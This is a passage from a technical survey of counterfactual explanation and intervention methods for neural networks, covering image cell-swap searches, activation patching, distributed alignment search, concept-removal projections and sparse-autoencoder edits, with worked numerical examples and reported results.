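4. Repeat from step 2, leaving out the cells already used, until the network predicts the target class.

Suppose the original class leads the target class by a logit difference of 3, and the grid has three cells, A, B and C. Swapping in the source image's features lowers the difference by 2 at A, by 1.5 at B and by 0.5 at C, whatever the other cells contain. The first round picks A and leaves a difference of 1. The second picks B, which brings the difference to −0.5 and changes the prediction. The explanation is A and B, the smallest set of cells that changes the prediction.

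A standard patching experiment on the same cells would swap each one separately and measure all three effects. The source image's logit difference is 3 − 4 = −1, so the gap between the runs is 4, and the normalised effects are 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.125 for C. The counterfactual explanation leaves out C, although C accounts for an eighth of the gap. If the original difference had been 1.4, either A or B alone would have changed the prediction, and the greedy search would have returned only A.

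Each round of the exhaustive search on a 7-by-7 grid takes up to 2,401 runs of $g$, and doubling the side of the grid multiplies that number by 16. Goyal and colleagues also propose a continuous relaxation of the search for the best single copy. It replaces the zeros and ones in $a$ with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and does the same for each row of $P$, so a cell can receive a blend of several source cells. Gradient descent can then adjust all the weights together, and an extra penalty can push them towards zeros and ones. On bird photographs, the relaxation found the same solution as exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases. The target-class probability it reached averaged 92% of the best available.

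### How many cells, and which ones

Goyal and colleagues' 2019 experiments used small networks and an older image classifier, VGG-16:

| Images | Cells in the grid | Average number copied |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 2.67 |
| Handwritten Sanskrit characters (Omniglot) | 16 | 1.46 |
| Birds, random target class | 49 | 7.4 |
| Birds, similar target class | 49 | 5.3 |

Changing the prediction between similar species takes fewer copies. The rest of the table is harder to compare because a cell covers a different share of the image in each network. The Omniglot classifier was also only 66.8% accurate, so many of its predictions may already have been close to changing. For the same images and network, the count also depends on where the researcher divides $f$ from $g$. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) found in *Making Heads or Tails* that moving the division to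 a slightly earlier layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, cut the average from 8.0 to 3.2.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the second input by keeping the original bird photograph fixed and changing the source image. The first edit replaced the same cell 78% of the time when the source images came from the same class, and 42% of the time when they came from different classes. So the location depends more on the source image's class than on the particular image, and it is reasonable to read the result as an answer to "why this species and not that one?" However, this measure covers only the position of the first edit, and the features copied there may vary more.

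A cell's position also only roughly indicates what the cell represents. In the VGG-16 network, each cell of the final grid draws on a region 212 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so a cell over the beak can carry information about much of the bird. The search found the correct location every time on a set of artificial images, each with a single shape in one of nine squares, but the grid lined up with the squares in those images.

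### A head replaced by legs

In one failure case from Goyal and colleagues, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. They suggest that the replacement may have served to turn the bird's shape around. Such mismatches were common. After the full series of edits, the copied cell and the cell it replaced contained the same annotated body part only 20% of the time.

A simple classifier shows why the search has no reason to match body parts. Many image networks end by averaging the cells and applying a linear classifier. If $v_i$ is the vector in cell $i$, and $w$ is the original class's weight vector minus the target's, then

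$$\mathrm{LD} = b + \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w \cdot v_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. Copying source cell $j$ over original cell $i$ changes the logit difference by $(w \cdot v'_j - w \cdot v_i)/n$. The best copy therefore takes the source cell most typical of the target class and puts it over the original cell most typical of the original class. If these are a leg and a head, the search swaps a leg for a head, and the classifier responds to the swap exactly as the formula predicts.

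Vandenhende and colleagues repaired this by adding a second term to the score of each copy. A separate network, trained on images without labels, gives each cell a vector $u$, and the similarity of original cell $i$ to source cell $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u'_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(u_i \cdot u'_k / \tau)}$$

where a small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. The search then maximises the target class's log-probability plus $0.4 \log s_{ij}$. Vandenhende and colleagues also let it copy from several source images of the target class. To save time, they discard the 90% of pairs with the lowest similarity before running $g$ at all. They tested the changes separately on the bird photographs:

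| Search | Cells copied | Same body part | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 5.5 | 8.3% | 0.81 |
| With similarity term | 6.8 | 22.0% | 1.02 |
| With several source images | 3.5 | 13.8% | 9.98 |
| With both | 3.8 | 36.0% | 10.82 |
| With both, after discarding pairs | 3.9 | 35.3% | 1.15 |

The number of copies fell from 5.5 to 3.9 because the method could choose from more source images. The similarity term by itself increases the number of copies needed, because the smallest set of copies that changes the prediction often pairs mismatched parts. A strict version, which only allows copies between cells in the same cluster, needed 9.3.

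The second network never changes what the classifier predicts from the patched features, so Vandenhende and colleagues call their explanations faithful. But it does influence which patch the user sees. The swapped parts matched 22.0% of the time when similarity was computed with the second network's features, and only 10.1% with the classifier's own. The classifier apparently doesn't group its features by body part, and a swap of a head for legs is evidence of that. The similarity term hides this evidence, much as a generative model can hide a classifier's response to unrealistic inputs.

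Matching parts may still help people learn from the explanations. Vandenhende and colleagues used highlighted regions to teach 25 people to tell pairs of bird species apart. With randomly chosen images, learners scored 80.5% after seeing the new explanations and 76.7% after seeing the 2019 ones. The gap was much larger, 82.1% to 64.3%, with images the researchers selected because the new method improved the matching most, so that result exaggerates the usual benefit.

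Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that two matching cells may both show background. Their method uses a segmentation model to exclude cells outside the animal. It then ranks the original image's remaining cells by their importance to the current prediction and tries the top ones first. With VGG-16, this reduced the average number of copies from 3.9 to 3.8 on birds and from 6.6 to 5.9 on dogs. Part matching over the full series of edits rose slightly on birds, from 35.3% to 36.5%, but for the first edit it fell from 39.6% to 38.4%. The improvement is small, and the segmentation model received the datasets' body-part annotations as prompts, which the matching score also uses.

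### How patching in language models differs

Patching experiments on language models usually copy an activation to the same position in the other run. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager", which should be followed by "is", and "The managers", which should be followed by "are". The two prompts align word by word, so the second position has the same role in both and $P$ is unnecessary. Two photographs of birds in different poses don't align this way. Fixing the positions also reduces the number of possible single swaps on a 7-by-7 grid from 2,401 to 49.

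*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes a little closer to a counterfactual explanation than the usual per-component score does. It patches one word position at one layer and records whether the model's output changes and what it changes to, but it does not combine patches when a single patch leaves the output unchanged.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest counterpart to the minimum-edit search, a method for selecting attention heads. The paper studies gender bias in GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". "She" refers to the nurse if the continuation is "was caring" and to the farmer if it is "was screaming". Vig and colleagues ran the prompt again with "he", copied the attention weights of selected heads into the original run, and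 measured the change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. One of their selection methods adds the head with the largest further effect at each step, like the greedy search over image cells. In the smallest standard GPT-2, ten heads matched the effect of changing all 144, partly because many of the others had the opposite effect.

This search maximises an effect and does not stop when the answer changes. One could stop it when the ratio passes 1, since the model then prefers the other continuation. But the search might often fail to reach that point, because changing the pronoun in the prompt itself raised the ratio by only 25% on average in this model.

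Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a task, look for a small set of components to keep, whereas the minimum-edit problem is to find a small set to replace. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests a proposed circuit by patching the components outside it with activations from a counterfactual input. If the circuit is good, the predictions stay almost unchanged. *MIB* also fixes the counterfactual input for each original in advance so that methods are compared on equal terms, while Vandenhende and colleagues let the search choose among several. One argument for patching that *MIB* reports is that each component takes only values it would actually take on some input. This is also true of each copied image cell, though a mixture of cells from two photographs may be unlike anything the network normally produces.

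The papers' references give no evidence that one line of work influenced the other, though missing citations don't rule it out. Goyal and colleagues cite no research on activation patching, and neither do Vandenhende and colleagues three years later. Vig and colleagues do not discuss the 2019 image method in their review of related work. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction*, which covers a wide range of patching methods, cites a different 2019 paper by Yash Goyal, on the causal effect of concepts, but not *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*.

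### Swapping a learned subspace

Image cells and attention heads are built into the network's design, but a concept may be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which directions in an activation vector to swap.

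Their toy example is a network that should answer yes only when both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20°, which gives two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs yes if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which is correct for all four possible inputs. To test whether $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second, we can use $(0, 1)$ as the original and $(1, 1)$ as the source. If they do, copying $h_1$ from the source should have the same effect as changing the input to $(1, 1)$, and the output should change to yes. But copying $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still outputs no.

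Rotating the activations back by 20° gives coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives $h = (0.60, 1.28)$. These values sum to 1.88, and the network outputs yes. The network stores its inputs separately, but not in single neurons.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, and picks one of its intermediate variables.
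2. For an original and a source input, the researcher works out what the algorithm would output if that variable had its source value and everything else stayed the same.
3. The network runs on both inputs, which gives the activations $h$ and $h'$ at a chosen layer.
4. A rotation $R$ turns both vectors. The procedure replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the original with those of the source, undoes the rotation and runs the rest of the network.
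5. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, with the network's weights frozen, to bring the output closer to the one from step 2. This repeats over many pairs of inputs.

The interchange in step 4, for one source input, is

$$h^* = R^{-1}\bigl(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(Rh) + \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_1}(Rh')\bigr)$$

where $Y_1$ is the subspace of the $k$ swapped coordinates, $Y_0$ is the rest, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the given subspace. With several sources, each adds a term of its own. Since the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, the formula can also take the form

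$$h^* = h + R^\top M R\,(h' - h)$$

where $M$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere. If $R$ leaves everything where it is, this is ordinary patching of selected neurons. The image method with aligned cells has the same form, $f(I) + a \circ (f(I') - f(I))$. Both take the difference between two activations and add a selected part of it to the original.

The image method and DAS choose the part to copy for different purposes. The image method runs a new search for each pair of photographs and only requires the prediction to reach the target class. DAS learns one rotation for a whole dataset, and the goal is for the network's output to match the algorithm's on every swap, including swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Geiger and colleagues score the result by the share of swaps on which the two outputs match.

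One test of DAS used a small network that receives four objects and answers yes if the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether each pair is equal. In the first layer, with eight rotated dimensions for each of the two equality variables, DAS reached 100% agreement. A search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%, where chance is about 50%.

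Because of this flexibility, DAS can succeed even on an untrained network that performs at chance. It could not raise the agreement when the layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because there were many more random directions to search. A successful swap in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence that the network normally uses that subspace. Input searches can also succeed without finding anything meaningful, as they do when they produce adversarial examples.

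Plain DAS requires the researcher to choose $k$, the size of the subspace, by trial and error. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns $k$ too. It replaces the zeros and ones in $M$ with values between 0 and 1, so that a source can contribute partially to a coordinate during training. Goyal and colleagues' relaxation similarly allows values between 0 and 1 in $a$, but they must sum to 1, the equivalent of copying one cell.

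### Cells that act only together

The greedy search works well in the three-cell example because the effects of the swaps are additive. Suppose instead that the logit difference is again 3, but two cells, D and E, each contain enough evidence for the original class. Swapping D alone or E alone leaves the difference at 3, since the other cell still supplies the evidence, but swapping both lowers it by 4. Swapping any one of five other cells lowers it by 0.7.

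Swapping D and E is enough to change the prediction, but the greedy search misses this pair because neither cell has an effect on its own. It swaps the other five cells one after another and stops when the difference reaches −0.5. The explanation is valid, but it is more than twice as long as necessary and omits the two most important cells. A patching experiment that scores single components would also give D and E zero, because their whole effect comes from their interaction.

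Mueller calls this problem overdetermination and argues that finding such causes may require searching over sets of components. He suggests greedy search as a compromise, since testing every combination is impossible. Greedy search helps when the first swap reveals the second cause, as with backup heads, which take over only after a researcher disables another head. Swapping either D or E alone does not reveal the other, so greedy search has no basis for choosing which component to add next.

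Testing every pair would find them. On a 7-by-7 grid, this takes about 2.8 million runs of $g$ if features can be copied from any cell to any other, but only 1,176 if they must stay in the same position. The 144 heads in Vig and colleagues' model form 10,296 pairs, which is also manageable, but larger sets soon have too many pairs to test.

Another option is to optimise all the swaps at once. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes one such method, differential binary masking, which learns a mask that selects neurons or other features. If D and E have mask values $m_D$ and $m_E$ between 0 and 1, and their joint effect is $4 m_D m_E$, then the gradient for each is zero when both values are 0. If both start at 0.5, each gradient is 2 and the two values can rise together. The minimum-edit search could use such a mask with a penalty on its total size. Vandenhende and colleagues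 list searching several regions in parallel as future work.

It is unclear how often pairs like D and E occur. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in trained networks, but that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He writes that when several components cause the same effect, each usually makes some measurable contribution, so a search that adds one component at a time can find them.

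## Computing an edit to a representation instead of copying one

Activation patching can only insert values that some source input produced. A researcher who instead calculates the new activation can look for the smallest change to $h$ that would change the model's answer. Because the last layer of most classifiers is linear, a formula gives this change exactly at that layer.

### The smallest edit at a linear output layer

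A linear output layer multiplies $h$ by one weight vector per class to get the logits. Let $u$ be the original class's weight vector minus the target's, so the logit difference is $u \cdot h$. An edit $\delta$ changes this difference by $u \cdot \delta$. Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $u$ makes the edit longer without affecting the difference, so the shortest edit that brings the two classes level points along $u$:

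$$\delta = -\frac{u \cdot h}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u$$

For $h = (2, 1)$ and $u = (1, -1)$, the logit difference is 1 and $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 2. The edit is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which gives $(1.5, 1.5)$, where the two classes tie. A slightly larger edit in the same direction changes the prediction. A patch could also produce a tie. If a source input has activations $(1, 3)$, copying the first of them into $h$ gives $(1, 1)$, but that edit has length 1, compared with 0.71 for the calculated one.

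The formula includes only two classes, so the edit can lead the network to predict a third. Suppose the weight vectors are $(1, 0)$ for the original class, $(0, 1)$ for the target and $(0.6, 0.6)$ for a third class. The logits are 2, 1 and 1.8 before the edit and 1.5, 1.5 and 1.8 after it, so the network predicts the third class. The edit also explains little by itself. It points along $u$ for every input and only its length varies, so it shows how close the decision was but not which features of the input led to it.

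Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use the same direction for the opposite purpose. Their contrastive projection is

$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h$$

which is $(0.5, -0.5)$ in the example. This is exactly what the smallest edit subtracts, so the edited activation is $h - C(h)$. The edit deletes the part of $h$ that separates the two classes, while the projection keeps that part and deletes the rest. After the projection the logits are 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 2 and 1, but their difference is still 1.

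Both formulas assume the output is linear in $h$, so neither holds at an earlier layer. The smallest edit is smallest in straight-line distance, which ignores how much each activation naturally varies. The projection instead assumes that only the contrast between the two chosen classes matters.

Jacovi and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa-large to predict people's professions from short biographies. They removed gender from its last-layer representation by iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can detect the concept. For pairs of professions, they measured the change in the predicted profession's share of the pair's combined probability. The largest change was 0.80, for paralegal rather than attorney, and the next largest was 0.23, for professor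 rather than teacher. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The measure depends only on the difference between the two professions' logits. The paper's contrastive projection keeps the part of the representation that determines this difference, so it did not affect these numbers.

Masking names and pronouns in the text instead changed the share by only about 0.11, though attorney was still the alternative that mattered most for paralegal predictions. Other words in a biography can reveal gender, so masking may understate gender's effect.

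### Reversing a feature that probes have found

Removing a feature shows what happens without it, but a counterfactual often requires changing the feature's value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep to make this change. The method takes a word's activation and a set of directions that INLP found for a two-valued feature, and returns two activations, one for each value.

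Let $h = h^N + \sum_i h^{(i)}$, where $h^{(i)}$ is the part of $h$ along the $i$th probe direction and $h^N$ is everything else. To give the feature a chosen value, AlterRep reverses each $h^{(i)}$ that lies on the wrong side of its probe's boundary, then multiplies every $h^{(i)}$, reversed or not, by a factor $\alpha$. With the single direction $(1, -1)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the part along the direction is $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the rest is $(1.5, 1.5)$. Reversing the first part with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(1, 2)$, the mirror image of $h$. With $\alpha = 4$, the value Ravfogel and colleagues used, the result is $(-0.5, 3.5)$, a much larger change than the smallest edit that crosses the boundary.

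They applied this to the language model BERT with sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy". The verb "is" is outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary, an edit that marks the verb as inside the clause should raise the probability of "are", which agrees with "officers". Before the edit, the wrong verb had about 8% of the two verbs' combined probability. The edit raised that share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase at layer 7 of 12. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, though it was already low. Probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer, but only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect, so a network doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can find.

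### Retraining a network to forget a concept

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, changed the network that computes the representation. Their method takes BERT, labelled texts, a concept to forget and a related concept to keep, and continues BERT's training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BERT}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

The first term covers BERT's original training tasks. The other two are the errors of small classifiers that predict the two concepts from BERT's representation. Because of the minus sign, BERT is trained to make the unwanted concept hard to predict, while the classifier for that concept is still trained to predict it. This produces a second version of BERT. Feder and colleagues train one classifier on each version, run both on the same texts, and report the average total change in class probabilities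 as the concept's effect.

They checked these estimates against real changes to the text, such as swapping a man's name and pronouns for a woman's or deleting the adjectives from a review. In the "balanced" rows below, the training data had no deliberate link between the concept and the answer. In the "biased" rows, they added a strong one.

| Concept | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
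| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | not tested |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, biased | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, biased | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.04, although for race in balanced data the estimate was still three times the true effect. INLP overestimated every effect, probably because it also removed information about other concepts. The paralegal figure of 0.80 also came from INLP, so it may be too high. CausaLM's weakness is that it compares two separately trained classifiers. It estimates how much a concept matters but doesn't identify an activation in the original network that carries the concept.

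### Adding named concepts

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, search for an edit that people can read. Their method takes a misclassified image, its correct label and a bank of concepts such as "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness". Each concept has a vector $c_i$, which a linear classifier learned from about 100 images with the concept and 100 without. The method returns a weight $w_i$ for each concept by solving

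$$\min_w \; \ell\Bigl(g\bigl(f(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\bigr),\, y'\Bigr) + a\lVert w \rVert_1 + b\lVert w \rVert_2, \qquad w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $y'$ is the correct label, used as the target class. The term with $\lVert w \rVert_1$ keeps most weights near zero. The limits keep each concept realistic by preventing the search from adding snow to an image that already has it, removing snow from one that doesn't, or adding more snow than the training images for that concept contained.

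This makes the edit longer but easier to interpret. In the two-neuron example, if the only named concept has the vector $(0, 1)$, the search has to add a full unit of it to reach $(2, 2)$, which is a distance of 1 from the original point. However, the limits apply to each concept separately, so a combination of permitted changes can still be unrealistic.

Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 image classifiers, each with a planted false association. In one, every training photograph of a dog had snow, so the network failed on dogs without snow. On average, the method ranked the planted concept among its top three for 95% of the misclassified images. For a classifier trained without the association, the figure was only 4%, so the method was responding to what each network had learned and not just to the images. A simpler version that adds one concept at a time scored 91%, so most of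 the success came from the concept vectors rather than the joint search over them.

### Features and directions learned without labels

A concept bank only contains concepts that someone thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned set. Its encoder turns $h$ into feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. To edit feature $k$, a researcher sets $z_k$ to a new value $s$, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$ so that nothing else changes. Since the decoder is linear, the whole procedure amounts to

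$$h' = h + (s - z_k)\, d_k$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used this edit to make the language model Gemma 2 write about chosen topics. On an earlier benchmark, AxBench, SAE features had done much worse at this than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by how well they matched the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned $s$ for each feature. For several sets of topics, the edit's ratings came close to those of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better. The experiment shows that the right feature can cause a topic to appear, but it doesn't show how small a change would be enough, because they chose $s$ for the best rating.

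*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) measures how much a class depends on a feature by permanently changing the final layer's weights. If feature $k$ contributes $d_{kj}$ to activation $j$, the method multiplies every weight on that activation by $\max(0, 1 - \alpha |d_{kj}|)$. The smallest $\alpha$ that brings the class's logit, excluding its constant term, to zero indicates the strength of the dependence. In a ten-class image classifier, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. However, the edit weakens every activation the feature contributes to, so it can also weaken other features that share those activations.

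An SAE has separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) explains why a concept needs two directions. Suppose a network writes a concept along $(1, 0)$ and something unrelated along $(1, 1)$. To measure the concept alone, a probe must ignore $(1, 1)$, so it reads along $(1, -1)$. The activation $(2, 1)$ contains one unit of each. The smallest edit that brings the probe to zero moves along the reading direction to $(1.5, 1.5)$, which removes the concept but also raises the unrelated quantity from 1 to 1.5. Moving along the writing direction to $(1, 1)$ is a longer edit, but it removes the concept and leaves the unrelated quantity unchanged.

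Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions for many concepts at once, from the activations of unlabelled images and the later layers of the network. Let the columns of $W$ be the reading directions, the columns of $S$ the writing directions, and $b$ the probes' thresholds. The shortest edit that puts $h$ on every probe's boundary subtracts $(W^\top)^+(W^\top h - b)$, where $^+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that aren't square. With one probe and $b = 0$, this is the formula for the smallest edit. Subtracting $S(W^\top S)^+(W^\top h - b)$ instead moves $h$ only along the writing directions. Training favours directions for which this edit makes the network's class prediction as uncertain as possible, on the assumption that the prediction should be uncertain when the presence of every relevant concept is uncertain.

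Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with three known concepts in eight dimensions. It recovered all the writing directions almost perfectly, and each probe detected exactly one concept. But they generated the data by adding concepts along fixed directions, as the method assumes, so the test shows only that the method works if a network represents concepts this way.

### Matching the output or matching the activations

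The edits described so far change one or a few features. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to produce an edit at every word position. Their experiment allows a direct comparison of two goals for the network.

Two language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, were given descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the author was in the wrong. This lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. A keyword search and manual check of 500 responses per model found that the written reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's opinion in 4 of Gemma's responses and 113 of DeepSeek's.

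Sampled responses differ in wording even when the prompt is the same, which makes them hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore put the same response after both prompts and compare the probabilities the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word) at each position. The difference is the effect of the suggestion, even where the suggestion doesn't change the text.

The edit module works just after the middle of the model. At position $j$ it computes $h'_j = h_j + F(h_j)$, where $F$ is the small network. One output layer of $F$ imitates adding the suggestion and another imitates removing it. The weights of the language model stay fixed. Im and colleagues trained the module with two different objectives:

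- Output matching minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the next-token probabilities under the other prompt and those after the edit.
- Activation reconstruction minimises the squared distance between the edited activations and the ones that the model computes under the other prompt.

They score both by KL recovery, $1 - \mathcal{L}/D$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the divergence after the edit and $D$ is the divergence without it. A score of 1 means the edit reproduces the suggestion's whole effect, 0 means it leaves the divergence unchanged, and a negative score means it increases it.

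On held-out test prompts, output matching recovered 47.8% for DeepSeek, while activation reconstruction recovered 20.4%. For Gemma, reconstruction could give a negative score. The reconstruction modules still came closer to the true activations.

This can happen because squared distance weights all directions equally, but the output may depend on only a few. Suppose again that the logit difference is $h_1 - h_2$ and the activation is $(2, 1)$. The other prompt gives $(6, 7)$, so the edit should lower the logit difference from 1 to −1. An edit to $(8, 6)$ removes 90% of the squared distance to $(6, 7)$ but raises the logit difference to 2. An edit to $(1, 2)$ gives the right logit difference but leaves the activation far from $(6, 7)$.

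The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the two modules also edit different positions. The output-matching module can edit every position in the prompt and the response, while the reconstruction module only edits from the final question onwards. Before the suggestion, the activations under the two prompts are identical, so there is nothing to reconstruct, but the output-matching module can still edit those positions to influence later ones. Some of the gap between 47.8% and 20.4% may come from these additional edits.

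To find out which of the module's edits mattered, Im and colleagues gave each edit a score based on gradients, then checked the scores by removing edits one at a time. For the ten edits tested in each response, the median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Many of the highest-scoring edits were at words in the question, such as "wrong" and "author", or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation.

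In the original models, patching these positions with the models' own activations from the run on the other prompt recovered 16.2% of the suggestion's effect for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as patching the same number of random positions. The module had therefore identified positions that also matter in the unedited models. But these positions account for less than a fifth of the effect, and the experiment covers only one kind of suggestion on one dataset.

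### Does a successful edit show that the model uses the feature?

An edit that produces the right output shows that the later layers respond to the change. Showing that the model normally makes that change requires further evidence that the activation moves in the same way when the feature varies in ordinary inputs.

This second condition is necessary because the smallest edit at the output layer can make any two classes tie for any input, as long as their weight vectors differ. The existence of such an edit is therefore not evidence of which features a network uses. A trained module with access to every position is even more flexible. Jacovi and colleagues raise a related concern, calling edits that follow gradients expressive but "quite opaque".

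In the loan model, the score is $h_1 - 2h_2$, where $h_1$ represents income and $h_2$ represents debt above £10,000. For the refused applicant, another £5,000 of debt would raise $h_2$ from 1 to 1.5 and lower the score from 1 to 0. A module trained to match the output could either raise $h_2$ by 0.5 or lower $h_1$ by 1. Both edits give the right score for every applicant who already has at least £10,000 of debt. Someone who looked only at the second edit would conclude that debt affects the decision through the income activation.

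Testing the module on new applicants would not reveal the mistake. Held-out prompts can show that a module has learned a general rule instead of memorising its training examples, but that rule can still differ from the model's own. Patching does reveal the mistake here. Copying $h_1$ from the run with more debt changes nothing, because income is the same in both runs, while copying $h_2$ lowers the score by 1. Activation reconstruction would also find the right edit. Output matching is therefore worse at identifying how an effect arises, although it is better at reproducing the effect.

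Restricting the edit helps most when the researcher fixes its direction without looking at the output. The probes in AlterRep learned to detect relative clauses from sentences whose verbs were all in the past tense, which doesn't distinguish singular from plural except in "was" and "were". Nothing in their training favoured a change from "is" to "are", so seeing that change after the edit is evidence that BERT uses the clause boundary. DAS needs stronger checks because its directions are trained to produce the predicted output. Even a restricted edit can affect more than the intended feature, as the overestimates from INLP show.

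Ravfogel and colleagues also tested cases where the edits should have no effect. Their edits made no significant difference in sentences without a relative clause, or in sentences where both nouns were singular or both plural. Edits to ten random subspaces with the same number of dimensions caused only small changes in the standard-sized BERT, and these didn't fit the predictions. However, a random eight-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 1% of the squared length of a 768-dimensional activation. If the probe directions contain more, the random edits were also smaller, which makes this control weaker. A fairer control would then match the size of the edits as well as the number of dimensions.

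Held-out tests are more informative when the new cases differ in kind from the training examples. Ravfogel and colleagues learned directions from one type of relative clause, and these directions also affected verb choice in sentences with other types, though less strongly. A probe that had only learned a quirk of one sentence pattern would be unlikely to transfer like this.

The most direct check is to change the feature in the input itself, as Feder and colleagues did with names and pronouns, and see whether editing the representation has the same effect. This is often impossible because many features can't be changed in a text without changing others. In those cases, patching the model's own activations at the places identified by an edit, as Im and colleagues did, at least tests whether the natural values there have an effect.

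An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the feature or may use it in a form that the probes missed. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that their probes find only linear directions, while the later layers of BERT are nonlinear.

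## Sufficient and necessary parts: pertinent positives and negatives beside denoising and noising

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow two terms from medicine to explain a model's answer. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of present features that suffices for the answer. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features whose addition would change the answer. For example, a doctor may diagnose flu because a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, and because the patient doesn't have the chills or sputum that would suggest pneumonia.

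The contrastive explanations method finds both a pertinent positive and a pertinent negative. For an MNIST image of a 3, the pertinent positive is a group of inked pixels that the network still labels a 3 when everything else is blank. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal stroke missing from the top of the image, and adding it changes the prediction to 5. The method's explanation is that the network labels the image a 3 because the first group of pixels has ink and the second does not.

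### One search deletes and the other adds

Let $s_i$ be the network's score for class $i$, let $t$ be the class it gives the original input $x$, and let $G(E(\cdot))$ be an autoencoder's reconstruction. The pertinent negative is the $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\max\Bigl\{s_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq t} s_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Bigr\} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x+\delta - G(E(x+\delta))\rVert_2^2$$

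where $\delta$ may only add ink. The pertinent positive solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\max\Bigl\{\max_{i\neq t} s_i(\delta) - s_t(\delta),\; -\kappa\Bigr\} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \delta - G(E(\delta))\rVert_2^2$$

where $\delta$ may only contain ink that the original already has. In this second problem the network sees $\delta$ by itself, so the search amounts to deleting as much of the image as possible.

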